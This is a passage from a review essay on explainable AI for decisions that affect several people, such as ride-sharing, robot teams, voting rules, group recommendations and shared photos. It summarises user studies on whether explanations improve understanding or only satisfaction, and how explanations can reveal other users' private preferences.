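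In a study of 116 people, participants answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with an animation of the same path. They rated the chart as more complete, but they did not feel they understood the robots significantly better with one than with the other. With filtered answers, they got 5.2 out of 6 questions right, against 2.3 with unfiltered ones, and they rated the filtered answers higher on every measure, including satisfaction and trust.

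These are large differences on a test of understanding, but the participants didn't question the software themselves. They read an answer chosen by the researchers and applied it to a map, for example by deciding whether a particular robot would rescue the victim there. The study shows that people can use good answers, but not that they can find out what they want to know by asking their own questions. The robots also shared one mission, so the summaries did not have to show whose interests had been given lower priority.

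A taxi service could offer Bob a similar tool. He might ask in which situations he is dropped off last and learn that it happens when the other passenger pays a higher fare. But the software can build answers only from the features its developers gave it, and they might leave out fares when they limit those features to keep the answers uncluttered. Since passengers who board at the airport tend to pay more, the software might then answer that Bob is dropped off last when the other passenger boards there.

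*Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, 2025) describes later extensions. One lets users ask about sequences, such as why the robots don't complete one task, then a second and eventually a third. The software translates the question into a logical formula, checks whether the policy could produce that sequence, and explains the obstacle if it can't. This works for up to nine robots and improved people's performance in a user study. Another extension covers robots that each have their own policy and see only part of their surroundings. The software has to combine their separate records without inventing behaviour that never occurs. In a study that used augmented reality, people did better and were more satisfied when they had these summaries. Answers about such robots can get long, so Boggess planned to have a language model shorten them, but acknowledged that it might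 change important details.

### Letting a language model ask the questions

Users may not know which follow-up questions would uncover the cause of a decision. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose the questions instead. The system is also called AXIS but is unrelated to the ridesharing agent of that name.

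The user asks an ordinary question, such as why a self-driving car moved to the left lane. The language model then investigates in a simulator, using four commands that add a vehicle, remove one, change how one behaves from a given moment onward, or look up what one was doing. After each simulation it writes a provisional explanation, and it stops when it has enough information or after ten rounds.

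In one scenario, another car cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows down to turn right, and the self-driving car changes lanes. When the model removes the other car from the simulation, the self-driving car stays in its lane. When the model keeps the other car but forces the self-driving car to stay in its lane, the self-driving car drives less safely and less efficiently. A third vehicle was giving way and had no influence. The model's explanation is that the other car's move caused the lane change. Without the simulator, one of the models gave the false explanation that the other car had created space to overtake.

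The method draws on a psychological theory that people explain an event by the factor that occurs with it across similar situations. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people tend to mention the drinking, because the driver would probably have crashed even without the tree.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models, all from late 2024 or early 2025, on ten driving scenarios. They used another language model instead of human participants to judge the explanations. It scored each explanation from 1 to 5 by comparing it with one written by experts, and also tried to predict the car's goal and next action from the explanation. In each cell, the result without the simulator comes first and the result with AXIS second.

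| Model | Correctness score | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 / 3.23 | 59% / 73% | 59% / 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 / 3.18 | 50% / 73% | 59% / 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 / 3.59 | 45% / 64% | 27% / 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 / 4.23 | 55% / 68% | 59% / 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 / 4.00 | 50% / 50% | 59% / 50% |

With no explanation, the judge predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions. The simulations therefore seem to have helped it predict goals for four of the models, but their effect on predicting actions was mixed. Each prediction figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The comparison also favours AXIS, because the researchers used the explanation from whichever round the judge had scored highest, and a deployed system would not know which round that was.

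AXIS did worst in situations where users might most need help. When another driver behaved irrationally, the models mostly failed to account for it and never simulated irrational behaviour. When a hidden vehicle mattered, they either missed it or treated every other vehicle as hidden. Newer models may do better, but people still need to test the explanations, because the judge marked some down for lacking exact times and distances that a passenger is unlikely to want.

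The approach could suit a taxi service better than traffic, where a simulator must rely on assumptions about how other drivers would react. The service can rerun its own dispatch program without Alice, or with her fare halved, and see whether Bob gets out first. If the program always gives the same result for the same inputs, this test faithfully shows whether fares mattered.

### Searching the record

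Users can also search recordings of what the agent did, instead of simulating what it might have done. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people request video clips of an agent driving on a simulated motorway. They use drop-down menus to choose how a clip should start and end, and what should change or stay the same in between. For instance, they can ask for clips in which the car moves from lane 1 to lane 4 while staying behind another car. The software translates each request into a logical formula and searches a library of recordings for matches. The menus allow 30,000 different requests.

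The researchers gave 13 graduate students a faulty agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then tried to crash. The students had to find out what triggered the change. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched a fixed selection of important moments. All first saw two clips of the fault and guessed its cause, then used their software to test the guess. They could score from 0 to 3.

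The ASQ-IT group's average rose from 1.00 to 1.88, and four of the eight people in it named the exact trigger. The other group's average fell from 2.00 to 1.40, and one of the five named the trigger. Three people in that group had the right answer but replaced it with a vaguer one. One of them said that even a hundred more videos wouldn't have helped, because he needed to rule something out and couldn't choose what to watch.

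With so few students, the scores are weak evidence, especially since the ASQ-IT group started lower and had more room to improve. How that group worked is more informative, because they could search for clips both with and without the suspected trigger, as anyone testing a suspicion needs to do. Bob could search the same way for every shared ride in the last three months and count how often he got out last. That would show him whether Tuesday's ride was part of a pattern, but not the reason for it.

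In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) try to infer an agent's goals from patterns in its behaviour. Like Boggess and colleagues, they build a graph of states and transitions from observations, without access to the agent's program or objective function. The user then proposes goals the agent might have, such as delivering soup in a kitchen simulation. For each state, the method calculates how strongly the agent's behaviour points to each goal. It uses these results to explain what the agent is trying to do, how it is likely to do it, and how a particular action helps or hinders. If much of the behaviour fits none of the proposed goals, the user can suggest others.

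This would be useful to an auditor if the operator refused them access to the program. The method has a threshold for attributing an intention, and lowering it explains more of the behaviour but less reliably. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that attributing intentions to an opaque program may not be strictly correct, but defend it as practical. The risk of attributing the wrong intention seems greater when people's interests conflict. If a taxi often drops off higher-paying passengers first, it may be prioritising them because of their fares, or they may just live closer to the centre. To tell which, the auditor would need rides in which the higher-paying passenger lived further out.

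### Three pictures of the same vote

If everyone sees the same picture, the choice of picture matters a great deal. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of explaining the results of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how a city should spend part of its money. In the study, 180 students in Zurich saw which of 24 projects would win a fictional vote under each of two rules, labelled only A and B.

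Rule A funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Rule B, the Method of Equal Shares, first divides the money equally among the voters, and a project wins only if its supporters have enough left between them to pay for it. With 200 voters and 60,000 francs, each voter would start with 300 francs, so a 5,000-franc project would need at least 17 supporters. This stops large groups of voters from using up the whole budget.

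Participants rated how fair the two results were, saw one of three explanations, and rated them again. The first group got a short description of each rule with a diagram. The second saw a chart of how much money went to projects that each simulated voter had supported. Under rule A, more voters got nothing and some got a great deal. The third saw pie charts that compared each district's and each type of project's share of the voters with its share of the money. These are the average fairness ratings before and after, on a scale from −2 to 2:

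| Explanation | Rule A (most votes) | Rule B (equal shares) |
|---|---|---|
| How the rules work | 0.11 to 0.16 | 0.54 to 1.03 |
| How benefits were spread among voters | Negative to slightly positive | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Spending by district and type of project | About neutral to −0.31 | 0.64 to 0.97 |

Ratings of rule B's results rose in every group, and rose most among people who read how the rule worked, although only 49% of that group felt they understood it well, compared with 87% for rule A. The description also raised trust in both rules, but the researchers changed the wording of the trust scale between the two ratings, so those changes are harder to interpret. No group rated the results again without an explanation, so some of rule B's gain may have come from thinking about the results for longer.

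The ratings of rule A are more troubling for this view, because the rule seemed fairer after one accurate chart and less fair after another. A city that wanted to defend rule A could choose the chart of individual benefits, and a critic could choose the pie charts. Showing Bob and Alice the same picture prevents the agent from telling them different things, but the picture can still steer both in the same direction. Letting users switch between several charts would reduce this danger, as long as the operator doesn't choose all of them.

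The Swiss city of Aarau used rule B in 2023 to distribute 50,000 francs, and about 1,800 of its 22,000 residents voted. The city explained the rule on its website before the vote and published the spending by district afterwards. Residents could see that every district had received something and that 17 projects had won, where rule A would have funded seven. Explaining the rule beforehand and showing the results later seems better than doing only one, since people need to know the rule to check the results, and seeing the results helps them decide whether the rule is a good one.

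### Controls for language-model agents

Language-model agents already show users some of what they do. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, discuss agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as preparing publicity for a product launch. ChatGPT's agent mode displays its steps as it works, but they argue that there are too many for people to review. The long list may even discourage people from checking. Users who spot a problem can pause the agent or take over the browser, but Jang and Sundar object that users can't give the agent a new instruction while it works.

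They propose three kinds of explanation. The first covers what the agent did, in what order and why. The second covers what it assumed and where it was unsure. The third covers how several AI agents divided a task and settled their disagreements. Without it, users may trust a result simply because several agents agreed on it, even though those agents may all have relied on the same source. Users should be able to choose which kinds they see and whether they see them before, during or after the task. Seeing the plan beforehand is especially useful when a mistake would have serious consequences.

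Jang and Sundar do not test this proposal in an experiment. They support it with a study in which people felt more in control when they could set the tone and length of a chatbot's answers, which is a much smaller choice. They also have a single user in mind. If an assistant serves a whole team, its explanation of how it settled disagreements would also have to cover those between team members. If two colleagues both ask for Thursday afternoon with the same client, the log should show whose request the agent overrode and which rule it applied. Charts like the one for the rescue robots might shorten the list, since they show only completed tasks and who took part.

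### Who gets to use the tools

Tools that let users ask anything are not much help to users who don't know what to ask. Before the study with graduate students, Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 people online and gave them about ten minutes of training. In four of the six multiple-choice questions, around 90% matched the request to the right clip or description, which is impressive for people with no background in logic. About 90% of the errors came from confusing whether the agent's car was behind or in front of another, or from misunderstanding the conditions on the middle of a clip. Several people found the system hard at first, and some asked for fewer options. The researchers have shown a benefit for finding faults only among graduate students, and they accept that the tool may be an unnecessary burden for users who just want a general idea of how an agent behaves.

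People can also miss a problem that is shown to them. Jang and Sundar cite research in which ordinary users failed to notice an obvious bias even though a clear visual explanation showed it.

This matters more when users compete. Suppose Alice knows how to search the service's records and finds that passengers who enter an early appointment get out first. If she uses this every morning, Bob, who never looks, will wait longer. Everyone has the same access to the records, but people with time and technical skill benefit more from them.

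Designers could make the tools easier to use in several ways. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with a fixed summary and letting people search for more detail. A quiz could reveal what a user has misunderstood, like the one Qian and colleagues used to choose examples for each user. A language model could turn plain questions into searches, although Amitai and colleagues warn that this would remove the limits that menus place on vague requests. The model could also run the follow-up tests, as AXIS does. Each of these gives the operator more influence over what people find, so anyone who wants to check should still have access to the original record.

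Not every user needs to investigate, either. If one passenger, journalist or consumer group shows that the service ranks people by fare, Bob benefits without searching for anything. This works for faults in the rule, which affect many people. An outdated entry in Alice's timetable affects only her and the people she rides with, and probably nobody else will look for it. For such mistakes, each user needs a simple list of the facts the agent used about them and a button to correct them.

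## Do explanations that please users also help them understand?

The four views define success differently, so a result that supports one of them may have no bearing on another. Most studies use one or more of these measures:

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the decision | Users rate the ride or timetable they got | The satisfaction view, and partly the fair-rules view |
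| Satisfaction with the explanation | Users rate the message | No view makes it the aim, but many studies report it |
| Trust | Users say how far they would rely on the agent | Mostly the satisfaction view |
| Prediction of the next action | Users say what the agent will do, and researchers check | The view that users should see the agent's behaviour, and some studies of fitted explanations |
| Identification of the goal | Users pick the agent's goal from a list | The view that users should see the agent's behaviour |
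| Quality of the user's own decision | Researchers compare the user's choice with the best one | The view that explanations should fit the user's goal |

The fair-rules view fits this list least well. Its supporters ask whether people find a division fair or accept a winner, which is close to asking whether they are satisfied with the decision. But a justification must also be valid, which only a proof can show.

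Satisfaction and trust are ratings, while the other three measures are scored against right answers. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, review 100 user studies and describe an older scheme that similarly separates how good and how satisfying an explanation is from what people understand and how well they perform afterwards. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers often declare an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it served its purpose. They admit that tests have problems too, since people may guess an agent's next action easily, and one action reveals little about an agent that takes thousands. Testing whether people can identify an agent's goal requires several agents with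 different goals, and it can't assess an explanation that states the goal.

### Naming the agent's goal

Bob wants to know whether the taxi service minimises delays or favours high fares. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested people on a simpler version of this problem in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, a video game whose character eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase her. Energy pills briefly let her eat the ghosts. One agent earned points for eating dots, another for eating pills and ghosts, and another for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so it learned to die quickly.

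The 100 participants, recruited online in North America and the UK, saw a moment from a game with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent had. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

- a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training;
- a text and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps;
- a sentence stating its next action;
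- a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action.

The table shows how well people did and how well they thought they did. "Confident" includes "very confident", and the last two columns are average ratings from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with 3 or 4 right | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Ease of finding the goal | Self-rated understanding |
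|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 44 | 68% | 57% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 9 | 45% | 37% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 8 | 55% | 28% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 47% | 24% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Someone who guessed every time would average 25% right, and about five guessers in 100 would get three or four right. Only the video clearly beat guessing for every goal. Even so, people often thought the agent trained to eat dots was after pills and ghosts.

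The ratings predicted these results poorly. People felt they understood the next-action sentence almost as well as the video, but they did little better with it than by guessing. When they were "very confident" about it, they were right only 21% of the time. They rated the expected rewards lowest, although these produced the second-best score, mostly because of one goal. About half the answers about the agent trained to die were correct, probably because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance.

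Saliency maps misled people consistently. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. When the agent was trained to die, people answered 37 times out of 100 that it was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues think the maps work only if the agent's neural network relies on the same parts of the screen that people consider important for a goal. Otherwise, a viewer who reasons sensibly from the highlighted parts will still pick the wrong goal. The overall score of 22.5% is too close to the 25% expected from guessing to show that the maps were worse than guessing.

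Towers had helped develop three of the four methods, including the video, so an independent test would be useful. Some participants also found the survey confusing, and the agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly. But Towers and colleagues point to two earlier studies with similar agents in which people also felt confident but did poorly. In the study of rescue robots, by contrast, the chart improved people's answers without clearly improving their sense of understanding.

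### Preferred explanations and wrong turns

People don't always prefer the explanations that help them most. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025; first published in March 2024) describes two experiments in which participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, an agent suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree (a diagram of yes-or-no tests that lead to the suggestion). About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and participants had learned to recognise the signs of a bad one, such as a mention of the weather.

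In the first experiment, 30 people used all three types of explanation. They liked sentences best and decision trees least, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with images. Decision trees took longest to read, but people made fewer mistakes in a row with them, perhaps because a tree made it easier to see what had gone wrong. The researchers found no sign that people did best with the type they preferred.

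In the second experiment, the agent chose the type of explanation for each person. It kept two sets of probabilities, $d_P$, which favoured types the person had liked, and $d_T$, which favoured types that had led to few wrong turns. It then mixed them:

$$d_B = \lambda\, d_P + (1-\lambda)\, d_T$$

A neural network predicted the driver's next turn and set $\lambda$. Suppose the driver likes images, so $d_P$ gives them a probability of 70%, but she makes mistakes with them, so $d_T$ gives them 20%. If the network gives a 90% probability that she will make the correct turn, $\lambda$ is 0.9 and she gets an image with a probability of 65%. If it gives a 90% probability that she will make a wrong turn, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the probability of an image falls to 25%. The agent therefore gives her preferences more weight when she is likely to make the correct turn anyway.

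Sixty people each tried this mixed strategy and one of four others. With the mixed strategy, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions and took fewer unnecessary steps than with an agent that followed only their preferences. People gave the preference-only agent more approval at the junctions, but when the researchers asked afterwards, they seemed to think the mixed strategy had suited their preferences better. If that result holds, a taxi service that asks Bob for a rating as soon as he has read its message may learn to send messages that he will think less of later.

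The mixed strategy did not differ significantly from giving everyone sentences or from ignoring preferences. Silva and colleagues conclude that it does no worse than the best single type, but with only about 15 people per comparison, assuming equal groups, they could easily have missed a difference. Most participants were university students. The agent could measure performance only because it knew the right turn at every junction, and nobody has an equivalent record of whether Bob should have waited for Alice.

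### Explaining a group's choice

None of these participants shared a decision with other people. Group recommender systems, which pick one restaurant or film for several people by combining their ratings, are closer to Bob's situation. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 271 people that tested whether explanations help people understand the rule behind such a recommendation.

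Participants saw how five imaginary friends had rated ten restaurants from 1 to 5. Four had similar tastes and the fifth did not. Each participant saw recommendations based on one of three rules: the highest total rating, the most ratings above 3, or "least misery", which picks the restaurant whose lowest rating is highest. If one restaurant gets 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 and another gets 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3, the first has the higher total, but least misery picks the second. A third of the participants got no explanation, a third read a sentence, and a third got the sentence with a bar chart.

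After six practice rounds, everyone answered six questions. They had to predict a recommendation, say what change would alter a recommendation, and spot mistakes. They got 72% right on average and rated their own understanding at 5.51 on a seven-point scale. The explanations made no significant difference to either result. But people scored higher with the least misery rule than with the rule that counts ratings above 3.

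Waterschoot and Tintarev add that a 2023 study by Barile and colleagues found no effect of such explanations on perceived fairness, perceived consensus or satisfaction. People's answers again differed between the rules. So in this setting, explanations appear to have achieved neither the goal of the satisfaction view nor that of its critics.

These results may not carry over to the taxi. Everyone in the experiment saw all five friends' ratings and the earlier recommendations, so they could often work out the rule. Bob usually sees nobody else's preferences. The explanations also gave rather little detail. For least misery, participants read that nobody in the group had a real problem with the restaurant, but not that they should look for the lowest rating.

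Explanations can have more effect when they come from someone in the group. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a study in which a member, typically the person who had set up the decision, explained why the group should accept an option. Groups that received such explanations were more satisfied with the final decision. People may give more weight to a friend's reasons than to a template, or the friend's reasons may be better.

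A language model can write less formulaic explanations, but they may describe the wrong rule. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) found that language models' recommendations often resembled those based on the highest total rating, while their explanations usually mentioned averages. The two rules agree if everyone rates everything. But if five people rate one restaurant 4 and only two people rate another, both giving it 5, the first has the higher total (20 against 10) and the second has the higher average (5 against 4). A user who believed the explanation would predict the wrong restaurant, even if the explanation seemed clear.

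### What an explanation is worth

In a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decision-making, explanations did not significantly improve decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) cite this result in *Explanations are a Means to an End* and argue that it is hard to interpret without knowing how much an explanation could have helped. They propose valuing an explanation by how much it could improve a particular decision. To do this, researchers must specify the available actions, the possible states of the world, a score for each action in each state, and how what the person sees relates to those states.

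Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The same method works for Bob when he decides whether to dispute a ride. Suppose the taxi service relies on a wrong fact, such as an old timetable, in 10 of every 100 rides. Bob loses 2 points for the effort of a dispute and gains 10 if he is right, so he gets 8 points for a justified dispute, −2 for an unjustified one, and 0 if he does nothing. He can see the full record of each ride, but it is long and hard to read.

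| What Bob has | Faulty rides disputed (of 10) | Correct rides disputed (of 90) | Points per 100 rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the error rate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The record | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| The record and a short list of the facts the agent used | 8 | 4 | 56 |
| The record and a reassuring message | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| The record and perfect reasoning | 10 | 0 | 80 |

With only the error rate, Bob does best never to dispute a ride, since disputing all of them would cost him 100 points overall. Guo and colleagues define three values, which in this example are:

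- The theoretical value is what a perfect reasoner gains from the record, here $80 - 0 = 80$.
- The human-complementary value is what a perfect reasoner with the record could add to Bob's unaided judgement, here $80 - 20 = 60$.
- The behavioural value is the change in Bob's actual results when he gets the explanation. It is $56 - 20 = 36$ for the list of facts and $8 - 20 = -12$ for the reassuring message.

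Bob might well rate the reassuring message higher, even though it makes him worse off. The list of facts yields 36 of the 60 available points, which is more informative than knowing only that it helped. Researchers can also calculate the theoretical value before writing any explanations. If it is small, they should test them on a different decision.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed only from the record and the agent's output can't help a perfect reasoner who already has both. It can only help people who would otherwise miss something. This result applies to a doctor who has the patient's file, but less often to Bob, because a real taxi service would probably not show him Alice's timetable. An explanation might therefore give him facts that even a perfect reasoner would need.

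They also applied their method to two older experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, so the content of the explanation may account for only a small part of the gain. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. No explanation raised their accuracy by more than about one point. The calculations suggest this was because the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's judgements already reflected.

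The method depends on having the right score for each outcome, as one reader objected in the comments on Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*. Suppose a program correctly advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it, and explains that the department mistreats women. She might enrol out of indignation. The program would score this as a worse decision, but she may have acted on something that matters more to her than avoiding regret. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where researchers have specified the decision wrongly. Disputes about fairness often raise the same problem. The method can measure how much an explanation helps Bob find a wrong timetable, but if he objects to the rule itself, nobody can score his decision without first choosing a standard of fairness.

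### What people do with explanations

Researchers can also start from what people want to do with an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers call an explanation actionable if it can change what people do. That definition also covers explanations that merely persuade, unless researchers specify which actions an explanation should support.

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, try to list the actions that explanations can help people take. They interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers, who imagined using an AI system to choose a drug dose or place students in courses. From these interviews, they compiled 60 actions and linked them to 12 kinds of information that people relied on. A developer can use the list to state what a piece of information should enable someone to do, and then check whether people do it.

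Many of the actions involved other people, such as calling a pharmacist, messaging another doctor or talking to a caregiver. This matters for an agent that serves several people, because a user may need an explanation they can pass on or defend. Tests in which one person answers questions alone don't measure whether the user can do this. Mansi and colleagues also count changes of mind as actions. For example, one doctor said that certain information would make them trust the system more. Trust is therefore one of many possible results on their list.

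The interviews covered what 14 professionals expected to do with a mock-up that didn't respond to clicks, so they don't show whether any explanation led to better doses or placements. Patients and students, who had the most at stake, did not take part.

### Acceptance as an aim

A supporter of the satisfaction view could reply that many users have no decision to improve. Bob has already taken the ride, and if the order of the stops was fair, knowing how the agent chose it won't get him to work any earlier. Resentment is unpleasant for him, and disputes about sound decisions waste other people's time. Groups also depend on their members accepting some decisions they dislike. On this argument, acceptance of a fair decision is a legitimate aim in itself, and a test of understanding measures something Bob didn't ask for.

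This seems right for decisions that are fair. But Bob can't tell in advance which decisions are fair, and often the operator can't either, so an explanation should be judged by whether it leads people to accept fair decisions but not unfair ones.

Existing studies have each tested only part of this question. The CMAoE study measured satisfaction but used only correct decisions, while the study of robot plans included bad plans but didn't measure satisfaction. Researchers could combine the two by having real groups divide paid tasks under a published rule. The agent would apply the rule correctly in half the groups, and use a wrong fact or break the rule in the other half. Each participant would receive either no explanation, a true message chosen to please, or a comparison of the agent's division with the one they wanted, along with a list of the facts the agent used. They could then accept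 the result or dispute it for a small fee, refunded if they were right. The researchers would measure satisfaction immediately and again a week later.

The results might look like these invented figures:

| Explanation | People who accept a correct decision | People who accept a faulty decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| True message chosen to please | 80% | 80% |
| Comparison and list of facts | 75% | 30% |

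The pleasing message would rank first in a study with only correct decisions. Both columns together show that it makes people as willing to accept faulty decisions as correct ones. Such results would be strong evidence against using satisfaction as the only measure. But the restaurant experiment suggests it is quite possible that the comparison would not help anyone find faults. If so, and if the pleasing message made people no more likely to accept faulty decisions than no explanation did, the satisfaction view would have the better case, because the message would make people happier without hiding faults they would otherwise have noticed.

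## How much may one user be told about another?

A list of the facts behind Bob's ride would help him spot a mistake, but some of those facts are about Alice. Kraus and colleagues raise the same problem in their example of two teachers, where Bob has to work until 4 pm, later than he would like, because Alice can't teach after 2. They ask whether the scheduling program should tell Bob the reason if he and Alice are friends, and whether it should if both are new to the school and have never met. They leave both questions open.

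The program can't give Bob the real reason for his hours without revealing something about Alice, because her limit is the reason. Leaving out her name doesn't help when there is only one other teacher. The program could cite a norm or a general fact without naming anyone, but Bob may still work out Alice's limit. Suppose the program tells him only that no other timetable was possible. He could have taught from 9 am to 1 pm, so if the school is open all afternoon, he can infer that Alice wasn't free for the full four hours from 1 pm to 5 pm.

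### What a total gives away

Numbers can reveal even more. In the storage example, Alice's bed is worth 2 to her and would displace Bob's, which is worth 4 to him. The abstract explanation doesn't mention Bob or his bed. It tells Alice only that including her bed would lower the group's total by 2. But if she knows her bed counts for 2, she can work out that whatever it would displace is worth 4.

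But Alice knows that her own bed is worth 2, so she can work out the value $v$ of whatever it would displace. The group would lose $v - 2$, and she has learned that this loss is 2, so $v$ must be 4. If she shares the room only with Bob and none of her own things would have to move, she now knows how much he values what he would lose. Zehtabi and colleagues don't make this calculation and leave privacy to future work.

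Even without an explanation, Alice could have inferred that whatever took up the space was worth at least 2, because the solver maximises the total and left her bed out. The explanation gives her the exact figure. In a larger group, the figure may combine several people's losses, in which case Alice can't tell how much each would lose. But she can ask about her other belongings, and each answer lets her calculate another value. If she and Carol compare answers, they may learn more than either could alone.

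The program could tell Alice only that the total would fall, without saying by how much. This reveals nothing new about Bob, but leaves Alice without a figure to check. A compromise is to give a range, such as a loss of between 1 and 5, though several overlapping ranges could still narrow down Bob's valuation.

Zehtabi and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Vasileiou, Xu and Yeoh, in which people preferred explanations that contained only information everyone already had. For the storage room, that information might be the size of the room and of each item. Those facts explain why some things have to stay outside, but not why Alice's bed is one of them.

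### The shortest valid reason

An explanation that has to mention other people's preferences could at least mention as few as possible. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this, although its reason for keeping explanations short is that people find them easier to read. In distributed constraint optimisation, each person has an agent, and the agents exchange messages to find the joint decision with the lowest total cost, so no central program has to hold everyone's preferences.

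A user asks her agent why the decision is $\sigma$ and not an alternative $\hat{\sigma}$. Let $F$ be the set of all the costs that the change could affect. The explanation lists every one of these costs for the actual decision, but it may list only some of them, $F'$, for the alternative. It is valid if

$$\sum_{f \in F} f(\sigma) \;\le\; \sum_{f \in F'} f(\hat{\sigma})$$

The costs listed for the alternative must add up to at least the full cost of the decision. As long as no cost is negative, including the alternative's missing costs cannot lower its total. To find the shortest valid explanation, the agent sorts the alternative's costs from highest to lowest and adds them up until they reach the cost of the decision.

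Rachmut and colleagues tested short explanations with an imaginary scheduling problem. The participant and three colleagues had rated times for two meetings from 1 (strongly positive) to 7 (strongly negative), and the system looked for the lowest total. It put the first meeting in the afternoon and the second in the evening. The participant wondered why they couldn't be at noon and in the afternoon instead. Putting together the explanations that different participants saw gives these ratings:

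| Meeting and person | Schedule chosen | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| First meeting: participant | 3 | 4 |
| First meeting: Bob | 1 | 7 |
| First meeting: Charlie | 1 | 3 |
| Second meeting: participant | 3 | 2 |
| Second meeting: Bob | 1 | 4 |
| Second meeting: David | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 22 |

The shortest explanation cited two ratings of the alternative, the participant's 4 and Bob's 7. They add up to 11, which is already worse than 10. Two longer versions reached 11 with milder ratings, one using three and the other four.

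Of the 64 people who compared an explanation using two ratings with one using three, 64% found the shorter one easier to understand, and 64% would rather use it to explain the decision to someone else. Of the 63 who compared two ratings with four, 81% found the shorter explanation easier to understand and 78% would rather use it to explain the decision. Nobody tested whether they understood it better. Brevity may not be the only reason they preferred it, because the short explanation relied on one strong objection to one meeting, while the longer ones combined mild ratings of both meetings.

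A short explanation also reveals more about the colleagues than its length suggests. Rachmut et al. count every rating cited against the alternative, including the participant's own. The three-rating and four-rating versions each cited two ratings by colleagues. All versions also began with everyone's ratings of the chosen schedule, so the shortest disclosed five of the colleagues' eight ratings and the other two disclosed six.

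Sorting by cost also makes the agent cite the strongest objections first, and these may be the ones people most want to keep private. Bob might not mind his colleagues knowing that he is neutral about an afternoon meeting, but a 7 for noon could make them wonder where he goes at lunchtime. The version with four ratings was more discreet in this respect, because it cited Charlie's 3 and David's 2 and left out Bob's 7. If people told an agent which of their preferences were sensitive, it could look for the least sensitive valid explanation instead of the shortest.

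Leaving out costs can also mislead the participant. They read that the alternative would score "at least 11" against 10 and may conclude that it was nearly as good, when its actual total was 22. The agent could correct this by giving the full total without a breakdown, but totals can reveal information about other users too.

The definition is useful when the decision is poor. If the user's alternative has a lower total cost, no valid explanation exists, and the agent's failure to find one shows that the user has found an improvement. In simulated scheduling problems with solutions that no single change could improve, users who asked about the best alternative for several meetings at once got a valid explanation in only 78% to 86% of cases. In the rest, their alternative was better. An agent should tell users when their alternative is better, even if it can't disclose the underlying costs.

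### Agreeing on a shared photo

Sometimes the conflicting preferences are themselves about privacy. For instance, people in the same photo often disagree about who should see it. Mosca and Such developed an agent called ELVIRA for these cases and describe it in *An explainable assistant for multiuser privacy* (2022). In their example, Alice wants to post a photo of herself, Bob and Charlie. Each prefers a different audience, defined by how many friendships may separate a viewer from that person and how close those friendships must be.

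Each person's ELVIRA agent scores every possible audience for the photo. It considers what its user would gain or lose from who sees the photo and how well the choice fits the user's values, such as making others happy or getting one's own way. Alice's agent adds up the three scores for each audience. Before recommending one, it checks whether another would score higher, whether another with at least the same score would suit people's values better, and whether Bob or Charlie would refuse. The recommended audience, limited to closer friends, scores 31.5, compared with −35 for Alice's own choice.

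The agent first tells Alice which audience Bob and Charlie each asked for, then explains why it didn't choose the one she wanted, for example because the others might suffer from it. If Bob wanted a very small audience, Alice may wonder whom he is avoiding. The explanation thus discloses one of Bob's privacy preferences, even though the agent is designed to protect his privacy.

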